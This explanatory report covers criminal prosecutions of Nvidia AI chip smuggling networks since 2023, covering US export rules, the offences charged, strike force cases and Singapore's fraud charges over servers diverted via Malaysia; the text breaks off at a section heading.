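# Criminal prosecutions of AI chip smuggling networks since 2023

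## The export rules on AI chips and how a breach is prosecuted

AI chips, also called GPUs, are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Nearly all the chips in the criminal cases come from the American firm Nvidia, and most of them changed hands inside servers, computers built around several AI chips, often eight. Since 2022 the United States has required an export licence from its Commerce Department before anyone sends the more capable chips to China. Chinese buyers still wanted them, and a trade in diversion grew up, in which middlemen send goods to a destination or user other than the one they declared to the seller or the authorities. Since 2025 prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have charged people they suspect of getting round the rules.

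The court papers from these cases are an unusually detailed public source on how restricted chips are smuggled and how the smuggling is detected. They interest people who think about international agreements on AI, because a body that countries set up to check compliance would probably have no power to arrest or search anyone. The papers need careful reading because most of the defendants have not stood trial, and much of the public information about them consists of accusations.

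### What the 2022 and 2023 rules restrict

The government imposed the first restriction privately on 26 August 2022, when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip, the forthcoming H100 or any system containing either to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued a general rule on 7 October.

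The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created one control category for chips above a performance threshold and another for computers that contain them. Anyone sending these items to China needed a licence, and BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant could justify approval. BIS justified the rule on military grounds, citing weapons design, faster battlefield decisions and surveillance. The rule also covered goods made abroad. Nvidia's chips are manufactured largely in Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over them because they are made using American technology and software.

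The 2022 threshold combined two measures, processing speed and the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia reduced the data rate and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS closed that gap by dropping the data-rate test. Nvidia (2023) told investors on 17 October 2023 that the new rule covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, a gaming card, along with any system containing one of them. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but the government brought it forward to 23 October for Nvidia's data-centre chips, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported. The date of a shipment therefore matters, because selling H800s to an ordinary Chinese company was lawful in August 2023 but was a breach by that December unless the seller had a licence.

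The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to three groups of countries, with exceptions for some close partners. US regulations label these groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). China is in D:5. Exports to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam now needed licences too, although BIS would normally grant them.

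Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were in none of the three groups. A data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur could therefore buy H100 servers with no licence at all, and it could go on doing so until 19 November 2026, when, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes, BIS extended the requirement to those countries. (A worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 would have closed the route sooner. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.)

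Sending the same servers on from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, however, required a licence. The China licence requirement covers exports from the United States, "reexports" (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers inside China. An item stays under US jurisdiction after its first sale. If the American seller knows that the servers will continue to China, the law treats the first shipment as an export to China, and the seller needs the China licence before they leave the United States.

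Whether a sale needs a licence depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going. Since 2023, a sale to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence even if the servers never leave Singapore. That gives a Chinese buyer a reason to use a front company, which places orders in its own name to hide the real buyer. In the same rule, BIS added to its guidance five "red flags", warning signs that a seller must resolve before shipping.

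### The H200 decision of January 2026

US policy on which AI chips China may buy legally has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was selling in China, and Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments. In August the government granted some H20 licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* pointed out that, that same morning, federal prosecutors in Houston had publicised the break-up of a ring they accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China.

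The formal change took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings, one on processing performance and one on memory bandwidth. The H200 falls under both, as does the MI325X from Nvidia's rival AMD; older chips such as the A100 and H100 do too. The conditions are heavy:

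- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports may not delay any American order.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

The 2026 rule does not legalise earlier unlicensed shipments. It made BIS's review policy more generous, but exporters still have to apply for a licence. An exporter who sent H200s to China in 2025 without one broke the regulations in force at the time. The new policy also would not have applied to most of the routes in the criminal cases, because it covers only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports to China from a third country. A defence lawyer might still argue at sentencing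 that the harm looks smaller now that the US government licenses the same chip, and a judge could give that some weight.

Few chips seem to have moved through the legal channel. BIS approved 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). A Commerce official told the committee in July that very few had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. Licensing records are normally confidential, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* noted, but the committee's chairman used a statutory power to release the approval figures.

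### The offences

US law has no specific offence of chip smuggling, so prosecutors charge several general offences, most importantly violations of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorises the BIS rules.

| Offence | What prosecutors must show, in outline | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the Export Control Reform Act, or conspiring to | The defendant wilfully exported a controlled item without the licence it needed, or agreed with others to do so | 20 years |
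| Smuggling goods out of the United States | The defendant fraudulently or knowingly sent out goods contrary to a US law or regulation | 10 years |
| False export filing | The defendant knowingly gave false or misleading information in the electronic export declaration | 5 years |
| Money laundering | The defendant moved money to promote such a crime or to disguise its proceeds | 20 years |

In a Florida case from November 2025, prosecutors charged one defendant with one count of conspiracy to violate export controls, four of violating the Act, three of smuggling, one of conspiracy to launder money and nine of money laundering, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The maximum sentences for these counts total 330 years. Judges sentence within federal guidelines, which usually lead to a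 small fraction of such a total.

Prosecutors can charge conspiracy even when the goods never arrive, because the crime is the agreement itself. Agents stopped two of the four exports alleged in the Florida indictment before they were completed. Prosecutors can also charge money laundering when the money is legitimate, because the offence includes bringing funds into the United States to promote a smuggling crime. A wire transfer from a Chinese buyer may therefore be evidence for a separate count carrying up to 20 years in prison. The Florida indictment alleges more than $3.89 million in such transfers.

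The defendant's state of mind is the hard part to prove. "Knowingly" means that the defendant was aware of the relevant facts, such as that the crates were going to China. Juries may treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. "Wilfully" also requires that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though he need not have known which regulation it broke. The Supreme Court settled that reading in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about dealing in guns without a licence. A broker who knew that the servers were bound for Shenzhen but honestly believed that nobody needed a licence has a defence to the main charge, but that defence is much weaker if he told a colleague to keep China out of the emails.

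Prosecutors therefore describe the deception at length in the charging papers. A false label or an invented contract helps get the goods out and tends to show that the person responsible knew there was something to hide. BIS can impose civil fines without proving wilfulness, but civil violations don't carry prison sentences. Singapore's prosecutors have taken a different approach, bringing fraud charges over the lie told to the server supplier.

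### Who investigates, and what the court papers are worth

BIS has its own criminal investigators in its Office of Export Enforcement, who know the licensing system and can ask a seller for its files. BIS officers posted abroad carry out end-use checks, which are visits to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Homeland Security Investigations handles smuggling and belongs to the same department as the customs service, whose officers can open outbound cargo without a warrant. The FBI does counterintelligence work and has wide experience with seized phones and bank records. The agencies usually work together. For example, Homeland Security Investigations, BIS and the Pentagon's Defense Criminal Investigative Service all worked on the Florida case. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to coordinate joint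 investigations.

A federal case often begins with a complaint, in which an agent swears to a written account of the evidence. A judge then decides whether the account gives probable cause, a fairly low standard, to believe that the suspect committed a crime. Complaints can include detailed evidence, such as quoted messages and shipping records, but the government chooses what to include.

An indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens that hears the prosecutors' evidence in private, with no defence lawyer present. At least 12 must find probable cause. This is the same standard as for a complaint, so an indictment is little stronger as proof of what happened. The Justice Department's announcement of the Florida case ends with a reminder that an indictment "is merely an allegation".

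A guilty plea is much stronger evidence. The defendant admits the crime in open court, usually alongside a signed statement of facts, and the judge must find that the facts support the charge. But the admission covers only what the two sides negotiated, which may be one count out of many, and it proves nothing against a co-defendant who is still contesting the case. A guilty verdict at trial requires a unanimous jury to find every element of the offence proven beyond reasonable doubt, after the defence has challenged the evidence. The trial judge or an appeal court can still set the verdict aside.

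### The records an ordinary sale leaves behind

Much of the evidence in these cases began as routine business paperwork. Suppose a genuine Malaysian cloud company buys fifty H200 servers through a distributor in Singapore in mid-2025.

Nvidia sells the chips to a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro. Nvidia (2026) calls firms that buy from it, including distributors, server makers and cloud companies, "direct customers", and those that buy through them "indirect customers". The first record is Nvidia's invoice to the builder, together with the serial numbers of the boards it shipped. The builder installs the boards, gives each finished server its own serial number, and keeps a build record that links the two sets of numbers. An investigator who later finds a server can use these records to trace it back to its first buyer.

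The distributor then sends a purchase order, and the builder's compliance staff check the names against the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. They also ask for an end-user statement, the buyer's written declaration of who will use the servers and where. This statement is the easiest record in the chain to fake, because at this stage the builder relies mainly on the buyer's word.

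If the servers leave from the United States, the exporter or its freight agent files a declaration in the government's Automated Export System. The declaration lists the consignee, the country of final destination, the value, the control category and either a licence number or the reason the shipment doesn't need one. A commercial invoice, a packing list and an air waybill travel with the goods. If the builder assembles the servers in Taiwan and ships them directly to Malaysia, there is no US declaration, and Taiwanese customs holds the equivalent record.

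Malaysian customs takes an import declaration when the servers arrive. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reported that Malaysia has also required its own permit for any onward shipment since July 2025. The distributor invoices the cloud company and gets a signed delivery note, and both companies' banks record the payments. The cloud company then enters the servers in its asset register, installs them in numbered racks and registers the warranty. Each later repair request gives the builder another record of a server's serial number and location. US rules require the parties to keep their export records for five years.

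Chips can be invoiced to one country and shipped to another even when everybody is honest. Nvidia warns investors that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the location of its direct customer's headquarters. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year the company reported in February 2025, yet the Singapore government said that only 1% of Nvidia's chips physically came to the country, according to Reuters reporting in The Standard. Many different parties also hold the records, including the chip maker, the builder, the freight agent, two or three customs services and the banks. In a licence-free sale like this one, US rules did not routinely require anyone to report whether the servers were still in their racks once the distributor had its signed delivery note.

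## 2023 and 2024: the Disruptive Technology Strike Force before the first AI chip arrests

Four months after BIS issued its first general rule on AI chips, the Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop hostile states from acquiring advanced American technology. The Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, issued on 16 February 2023, named China, Iran, Russia and North Korea as the adversaries. The technologies it listed as at risk included supercomputing, artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biosciences and advanced manufacturing equipment. Although AI was covered from the start, the departments announced no case over smuggled AI chips in 2023 or 2024.

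### How the strike force worked

The Justice Department's National Security Division and BIS led the strike force. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations supplied agents, and 14 US Attorneys' Offices supplied prosecutors. These offices covered 12 metropolitan regions, including Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, New York and San Jose. In February 2024 the strike force added the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and teams for eastern North Carolina, western Texas and southern Georgia. It had teams in 17 locations by the end of that year.

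Each local team brought together agents from the member agencies and prosecutors. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS from December 2021, said in a speech near the end of his term that analysts from those agencies worked together in Washington to support the local teams (Axelrod, 2024, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*). At a two-day meeting in Phoenix, the teams reported on their first year, and investigators discussed case studies and techniques in a closed session, according to the Justice Department's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit*.

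Some leads came from banks, which must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury when a transaction looks criminal. BIS and the Treasury gave banks key terms to include in reports about possible export evasion, so that BIS analysts could find those reports. By December 2024 the analysts had read more than 1,400 of them and acted on more than 160, by sending a new lead to agents, advancing an existing case or preparing an Entity List nomination. Companies also reported more of their own possible violations. Axelrod said significant disclosures rose by nearly 70% after BIS warned that it would treat deliberately not disclosing a violation as an aggravating factor.

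In October 2024, BIS also began automatically checking every foreign party to a licence application against intelligence records. Staff had previously done this by hand for about 800 of roughly 40,000 applications a year. But the automated check covers only licence applications, so it would have missed a front company in Malaysia, where buyers didn't yet need a licence.

### The first cases

On 16 May 2023 the Justice Department announced charges in five cases. A Greek defence contractor allegedly sent military and laboratory electronics to Russia, and two Russians living in Florida allegedly supplied aircraft parts to Russian airlines. In separate cases, two software engineers allegedly stole source code for Chinese companies, one from Apple's self-driving car project and the other from firms that made precision-measurement software. In the fifth case, an employee of a Chinese company allegedly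 supplied Iran with graphite suitable for missile parts.

The Greek case, from the strike force's first months, resembles the later chip cases in its alleged use of fake end users and transshipment through friendly countries, though the products were different. The complaint alleges that the contractor signed false end-user statements telling American suppliers that his own company would keep the goods. In one message he allegedly wrote, "I sign that the items are only for Netherlands", and added a winking face.

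By its first anniversary the strike force had 14 cases. The Justice Department's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024) sorted them by the country that was to receive the goods or information:

| Destination | Cases | What prosecutors said the defendants sent, stole or tried to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7 | Semiconductors and other electronics, some for drones and guided missiles; aircraft parts; equipment used in quantum cryptography and nuclear weapons testing |
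| China | 4 | Confidential files in three cases, on missile detection, manufacturing software and self-driving cars; accelerometers for aerospace and military systems in the fourth |
| Iran | 3 | Parts for drones and ballistic missiles; graphite; equipment from suppliers to the military, aerospace and firefighting industries |

Only one of the four China cases involved physical goods. The other three were thefts of information by former employees, which leave different evidence, such as download logs on a company network. The strike force's early experience with smuggled hardware came mostly from Russia cases.

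The Strike Force's total reached 24 cases against 34 defendants by 16 September 2024, according to a Justice Department announcement that Texas Border Business reposted as *Three Cases Tied to Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. The new cases concerned drone electronics and laser welding machines for Russia, and a Chinese defence engineer who allegedly tricked American researchers into emailing him aerospace software. Perkins Coie's *Strike Force Cases Highlight Focus on National Security Priorities* (2024) reported two more cases, both about aircraft parts for Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement*, a review of 2024, put the final count at 26 cases since the launch, 15 of them brought in 2024.

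### Whether any of them concerned AI chips

In these announcements, the departments did not accuse anyone of exporting an AI chip or a server containing one. The word "semiconductor" appears often, especially in the Russian cases, but it covers nearly every electronic component, and one defendant allegedly shipped hundreds of thousands of them. The BIS review of 2024, which also covers enforcement outside the strike force, mentions no AI chip smuggling either. It does mention a Chinese citizen who pleaded guilty to exporting a machine for making semiconductors, and a $500,000 penalty on the manufacturer GlobalFoundries for shipping semiconductor wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List.

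The case closest to AI chip smuggling came in March 2024, when agents arrested Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer in California. The departments credited the arrest to the strike force. The Justice Department said in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* that he had copied more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The files covered the hardware and software of the data centres in which Google trains and runs large AI models. According to the indictment, he avoided detection by Google's security software by pasting the material into a notes program and converting it to PDF files before uploading it. He also allegedly let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China.

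A superseding indictment later replaced the original four counts against Ding with seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (Justice Department, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*), and a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. He took information about AI computing, and nobody accused him of shipping chips. No early strike force case involved smuggled AI chips, but Ding's case did concern AI chips if stolen designs and technical files are counted.

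Prosecutors in Houston have described a 2025 conviction as the country's first for AI chip diversion, and the announcements from 2023 and 2024 are consistent with that. Those announcements don't show when investigations began, however, because agents work in secret and a court can keep an indictment sealed until an arrest. Several investigations may have been under way in a year with no public chip cases.

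### What was already happening

Several alleged chip schemes began in these years, according to later charging papers. The account in the California complaint of August 2025 begins in October 2022, the month of the first general rule. The Justice Department says the alleged conspiracy in the Florida case ran from September 2023 to November 2025. Lucas (2026) reported in *‘Do Not Mention China’* that the alleged conspiracy in another case, which prosecutors announced in March 2026, also began in 2023. The account in the Houston papers begins in October 2024. If these dates are right, at least three groups were at work before the strike force's first anniversary.

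Journalists had found signs of the trade by then. In June 2023, Reuters reported that vendors in Shenzhen's electronics market were offering A100s for about $20,000 each, roughly double the usual price. In January 2024, it reported that Chinese military bodies, universities and state-run AI institutes had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips over the previous year. Reuters published its best-documented reporting on servers in April 2024.

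For that investigation, Reuters searched hundreds of Chinese tender documents, the public notices of bids and contract awards, for purchases completed after 17 November 2023, the date originally set for the wider US rule. It found that ten Chinese organisations had obtained servers containing restricted Nvidia chips through tenders fulfilled between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024. Super Micro, Dell and the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had made the servers. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state-run aviation research centre and the earthquake administration of Hubei province. The 11 sellers were little-known Chinese retailers.

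Tenders are good evidence that a buyer received a particular product, because both sides have reason to describe it correctly, but they are much weaker evidence of smuggling. Reuters could not establish whether the retailers had stocked up before the rules tightened, and Nvidia replied that the tenders specified products that had been widely available before then. The search also could not measure the whole trade, because private technology companies don't have to publish their purchases, and they have more use for large clusters of AI chips than buyers such as an earthquake office.

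The tenders also didn't show who had sent the servers to China, which an American prosecutor would have to prove. They listed only the last seller in the chain, usually a Chinese retailer whom US agents could not arrest. Investigators could still have started from the tenders if the server makers had been able to match the machines to their own sales records.

Later press reports suggested much larger quantities than the small batches in the January tenders. In August 2024 a trader told the New York Times that he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips from Hong Kong to mainland China. He showed the newspaper messages arranging a $103 million delivery, though this was only one trader's account.

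### Why the arrests came so late

The simplest explanation for the lack of earlier AI chip arrests is that the rules were new. The first arrests, in August 2025, came less than three years after the October 2022 export controls, and many Chinese buyers had less need of smugglers while the A800 and H800 were still legal.

Export investigations often take that long or longer. FBI agents searched the former Apple engineer's home in June 2018, and the indictment became public nearly five years later. (He told the agents he had no travel plans and flew to China that night.) In the measurement-software case, the arrest came about two years and eight months after the search. The next table shows the time between the start of the alleged conduct and the public charges in several other cases.

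| Goods or information | Start of the conduct, according to prosecutors | Charges public | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser welding machines, Russia | 2015 | September 2024 | 9 years |
| Military and laboratory electronics, Russia | 2017 | May 2023 | 6 years |
| Graphite, Iran | March 2019 | May 2023 | 4 years |
| Drone electronics, Russia | February 2022 | September 2024 | 2½ years |
| Google AI files, China | May 2022 | March 2024 | 2 years |
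| AI chips, China (Florida case) | September 2023 | November 2025 | 2 years |
| AI chips, China (March 2026 case) | 2023 | March 2026 | 2 to 3 years |

The gaps in the chip cases are near the short end of the range, so they give little reason to think that prosecutors were unusually slow over AI chips. These gaps overstate how long the investigations took, because they include the time before anyone noticed the conduct. Agents can move faster when suspects deal directly with an American supplier. In the aircraft-parts case, they arrested the two men about eight months after the pair travelled to Arizona to try to buy brake systems.

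Other priorities probably mattered too. Russia invaded Ukraine two months after Axelrod took his post, and half of the strike force's first 14 cases concerned Russia. BIS had about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts. In 2021, Americans made more than 32 million exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, or over 200,000 for each agent. Axelrod called the choice of investigations "a zero-sum game", since every case his staff took on meant leaving others alone.

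Axelrod's account gives less support to the idea that BIS overlooked advanced chips. He listed advanced semiconductors among the strike force's priorities and said that more than 85% of BIS cases in the previous year involved a priority technology, user or use. BIS also had ways to restrict trade with Chinese buyers without an arrest. In 2023 it fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million, its largest standalone civil penalty, over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. By late 2024 the strike force had also nominated more than 20 parties in the AI and quantum fields for the Entity List.

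BIS had only 11 officers abroad, in nine locations, at the end of 2024. The shortage would have mattered most for servers sold through South-East Asia. With help from foreign governments, BIS still completed more than 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries that year. But it had no licence file on a sale to Malaysia, so it relied on someone else to give it a reason to visit.

The new rules and the normal length of an investigation account for most of the delay. Indictments rarely include the date when agents received their first lead, so it is hard to say how much faster a larger staff would have worked.

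### The strike force after 2024

The Trump administration reorganised the Justice Department's national security work soon after taking office in January 2025. In February Attorney General Pamela Bondi disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture, which enforced Russia sanctions and had helped bring the strike force's Russian cases. She also closed the National Security Division's Corporate Enforcement Unit. The division's acting head lost that post on 10 February, and other senior prosecutors received new assignments, according to Akin Gump's *President Trump Places His Early Mark on Export Controls* (2025).

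Export enforcement kept its political support. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a BIS conference in 2025 that the bureau was on the front line of a conflict between great powers, and he singled out China as a relentless threat. Pryor Cashman's *In the Strike Zone* predicted that the new administration would keep prosecuting export violations aggressively. The law firm thought the strike force was suited to that work but considered its future uncertain with KleptoCapture gone.

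The strike force's member agencies went on to investigate AI chip smuggling, and three of the five worked on the Florida case. These agencies had cooperated on export crimes long before 2023, so their involvement alone doesn't make it a strike force case. The prosecutors came from the Middle District of Florida, which was not one of the 14 founding offices or the three districts added in 2024. The California and Houston chip cases did come from founding offices. The Ding case has the firmest link to the strike force, since the Justice Department said when it announced his arrest that the strike force had coordinated it.

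## From February 2025: Singapore's fraud charges over servers sent to Malaysia

Police and customs officers in Singapore made the first arrests in the AI chip cases on 26 February 2025, about six months before the first American arrests. They raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records. They were investigating 22 individuals and companies for suspected fraud, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Suppliers including Dell and Super Micro had sold servers to companies in Singapore, and the servers then went to Malaysia.

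By mid-November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, and all the cases were still pending.

### The tip and the first charges

K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, told reporters on 3 March 2025 that the inquiry began with an anonymous tip. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' full *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he said that the tip had not come from any government and that the United States had made no request. He did not say who might have sent the tip, when it arrived or what it contained.

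The timing made many people doubt that the case was purely local. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an AI assistant that alarmed American investors. US officials were reportedly looking into whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore and elsewhere. American lawmakers wanted strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) recounted. On 18 February, eight days before the raids, Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, promised Parliament that the government would investigate any company that used deception to evade export controls it was subject to.

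The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* reported that the case came to light after the American inquiry into DeepSeek, whereas Shanmugam called the case independent. Both could be right, because the publicity may have prompted somebody with inside knowledge to write in, or led the police to take a tip more seriously than they would have a year earlier. There is no public evidence for either explanation.

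On 27 February prosecutors charged three of the nine people arrested. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of Aperia International, a Singapore technology company, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. The third was Li Ming, a Chinese national whom the police later described as the controller of another Singapore company, Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors accused Li of falsely presenting Luxuriate Your Life as the end user of servers in 2023, according to court documents cited in a Straits Times report that the Malay Mail summarised. They accused Wei and Woon of assuring a supplier in 2024 that only the authorised end user would receive the goods.

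### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) restated that policy in November 2026. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had earlier said that Singapore would follow internationally agreed export control regimes but had no legal duty to enforce unilateral ones. The American AI chip rules are unilateral, so breaking them in Singapore is not in itself a crime there.

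The government also says it expects companies to take foreign controls into account and will act against those that dishonestly evade them. If a buyer lies to a supplier about who will use the servers, Singapore can prosecute the lie under section 424B of its own Penal Code, which covers fraud by false representation. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison for each charge, the same as for a breach of the American export control statute.

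The police set out the alleged offence most clearly in April 2026, in the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). On that wording, prosecutors have to prove three things:

- The defendant made a representation to the supplier, for example that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers.
- The representation was false.
- The defendant made it dishonestly.

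The Aperia executives face charges of conspiring to do this, so prosecutors must also prove that they agreed on it.

The fraud charges don't depend on where the servers ended up or what was inside them. Suppose a company tells Dell that it will use twenty servers itself when it has already agreed to sell them to another firm. It has made a false statement even if the servers hold ordinary processors and never leave Singapore. Prosecutors therefore don't need a witness in China, the serial number of an Nvidia board, or proof that the defendants knew they were breaking American law. Proof that restricted chips reached China would still help them, because it would explain the motive for lying, and a judge might well treat the offence as more serious.

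Dishonesty is probably the hardest element to prove. Singapore's Penal Code defines it as acting with the intention of causing wrongful gain or wrongful loss, and a supplier that was paid in full may not have lost any money. Prosecutors could answer that the buyer gained goods the supplier would otherwise have refused to sell. That argument fits Shanmugam's short definition of fraud as making false statements to induce people to do something they would not otherwise have done.

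The meaning of "end user" is also open to argument. A cloud company keeps its servers and rents out computing time, so both the company and its customers use the machines, in different senses. A leasing company may own servers that sit in somebody else's building. Buyers can also make a promise not to transfer goods, like the one Wei and Woon allegedly gave, in good faith and break it later. To rule that out, prosecutors presumably need evidence of what the buyers were planning when they made the promise.

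In March 2025, Shanmugam described a wider case than the charges that followed. He said that declarations to Singapore's own agencies, including on customs documents, might have misstated the servers' final destination, in which case those agencies would have been defrauded. The fraud charges that the police have since described concern statements to suppliers, which makes the case easier to bring. An invoice showing that the company resold the servers may be enough to prove that a declared end user was false, but to prove that a declared destination was false, prosecutors would have to find out where the servers went after Malaysia.

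### The evidence described in court

The Star's *Singapore adds charges against men suspected of server fraud* (2025) reported that prosecutors gave Wei and Woon a second fraud charge each at a hearing on 6 March 2025, so they faced one for each supplier they had allegedly deceived. Prosecutors also charged Li over unauthorised use of a bank account.

CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips* gives the fullest account of that hearing. The prosecutor, Ng Yi Wen, said that questioning and investigation since the arrests had allowed the Commercial Affairs Department, the police unit for financial crime, to identify Dell and Super Micro as the two suppliers. If he meant this literally, the police arrested the men before they had fully worked out whom the men had lied to. Ng then listed what investigators were doing:

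- They had seized 42 devices (laptops, phones and computers) and were still examining them.
- They had asked banks for statements, to trace where money had come from and gone.
- They were taking statements from existing witnesses and from "new persons of interest" whom the documents had brought to their attention.
- They planned to ask foreign law enforcement agencies for help.

On this basis he asked the court to keep both men in custody for another eight days, and the court agreed. The defence lawyers did not object, although they said they had not yet had direct contact with their clients.

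The messages to the suppliers are likely to be the decisive documents, because the charges depend on their exact words. The suppliers should still have copies even if a buyer deleted its own. Dell dealt with Aperia through a Singapore branch, which the police named as the victim in one of the charges, and the police can presumably demand that branch's records under local law. Super Micro's records are harder to get because the company is based in California.

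In November 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs complained publicly that Super Micro had given the police only limited cooperation. Singaporean officials had raised the problem with the American authorities in July 2025, and from that September they repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help, with little result. The complaint came from the police inquiry into Megaspeed, another Singapore company that bought servers, and the ministry did not say whether the missing records affected the charges against Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life. The records could matter most in Li's case, since both of his fraud charges concern what he told Super Micro. But prosecutors went ahead with those charges in July 2026, so they must have thought they had enough evidence.

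### How the case grew in 2026

More than a year later, on 2 April 2026, prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer. They accused her of conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell between November 2023 and February 2025.

The case became much larger in July, when the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) added Asus, a Taiwanese computer maker, to the list of suppliers and gave the same period for the alleged deception of all three. The start date suggests a link to the chip rules that the United States had widened in October 2023, and the end date is the month of the raids. If the charges are right, Aperia misled three large suppliers for about 15 months, and there is no public sign that any of them reported it.

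Prosecutors also charged four companies, the first to be charged in the investigation. Three belong to what the police call the Aperia Group, and the fourth is Luxuriate Your Life. The companies are allegedly liable because, the police say, their executives made the false statements while acting as company officers.

The July statement describes Li's alleged lies in more detail than the earlier charges did. Twice in November 2023, he allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and rent them out, and he allegedly posed as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, which prosecutors say he controlled. They have also charged him with fraudulent trading, which here means knowingly taking part in running a business for a fraudulent purpose.

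The table combines the police statements with press reports of the hearings.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Charges by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
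| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 1 of abetting unauthorised access to another company's bank account, 1 of abetting a director's failure of diligence |
| Aperia International | Buyer of servers | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Buyer of servers | 2 of fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Buyer of servers | 1 of fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer of servers | 2 of fraud |
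| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of NJ Global Financial and Superphi | 41 of consenting to money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | Bought servers from Aperia International | 35 of money laundering |
| Superphi | Bought servers from Aperia International | 6 of money laundering |

The money laundering charges against the Aperia executives probably came from the bank records that investigators began requesting in March 2025. Lim and Woon each allegedly received about S$1.2 million in their personal accounts, and prosecutors attribute about S$1 million of that to crime. Wei allegedly received about S$5.8 million, including S$3.2 million in criminal proceeds. His remaining charge concerns a house valued at about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million). He allegedly put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards the house, which he bought between July and October 2024, according to The Straits Times'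 *Nvidia chips case*. The police have barred the sale of the house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, but neither step permanently takes ownership away from the defendants.

### The 917 servers

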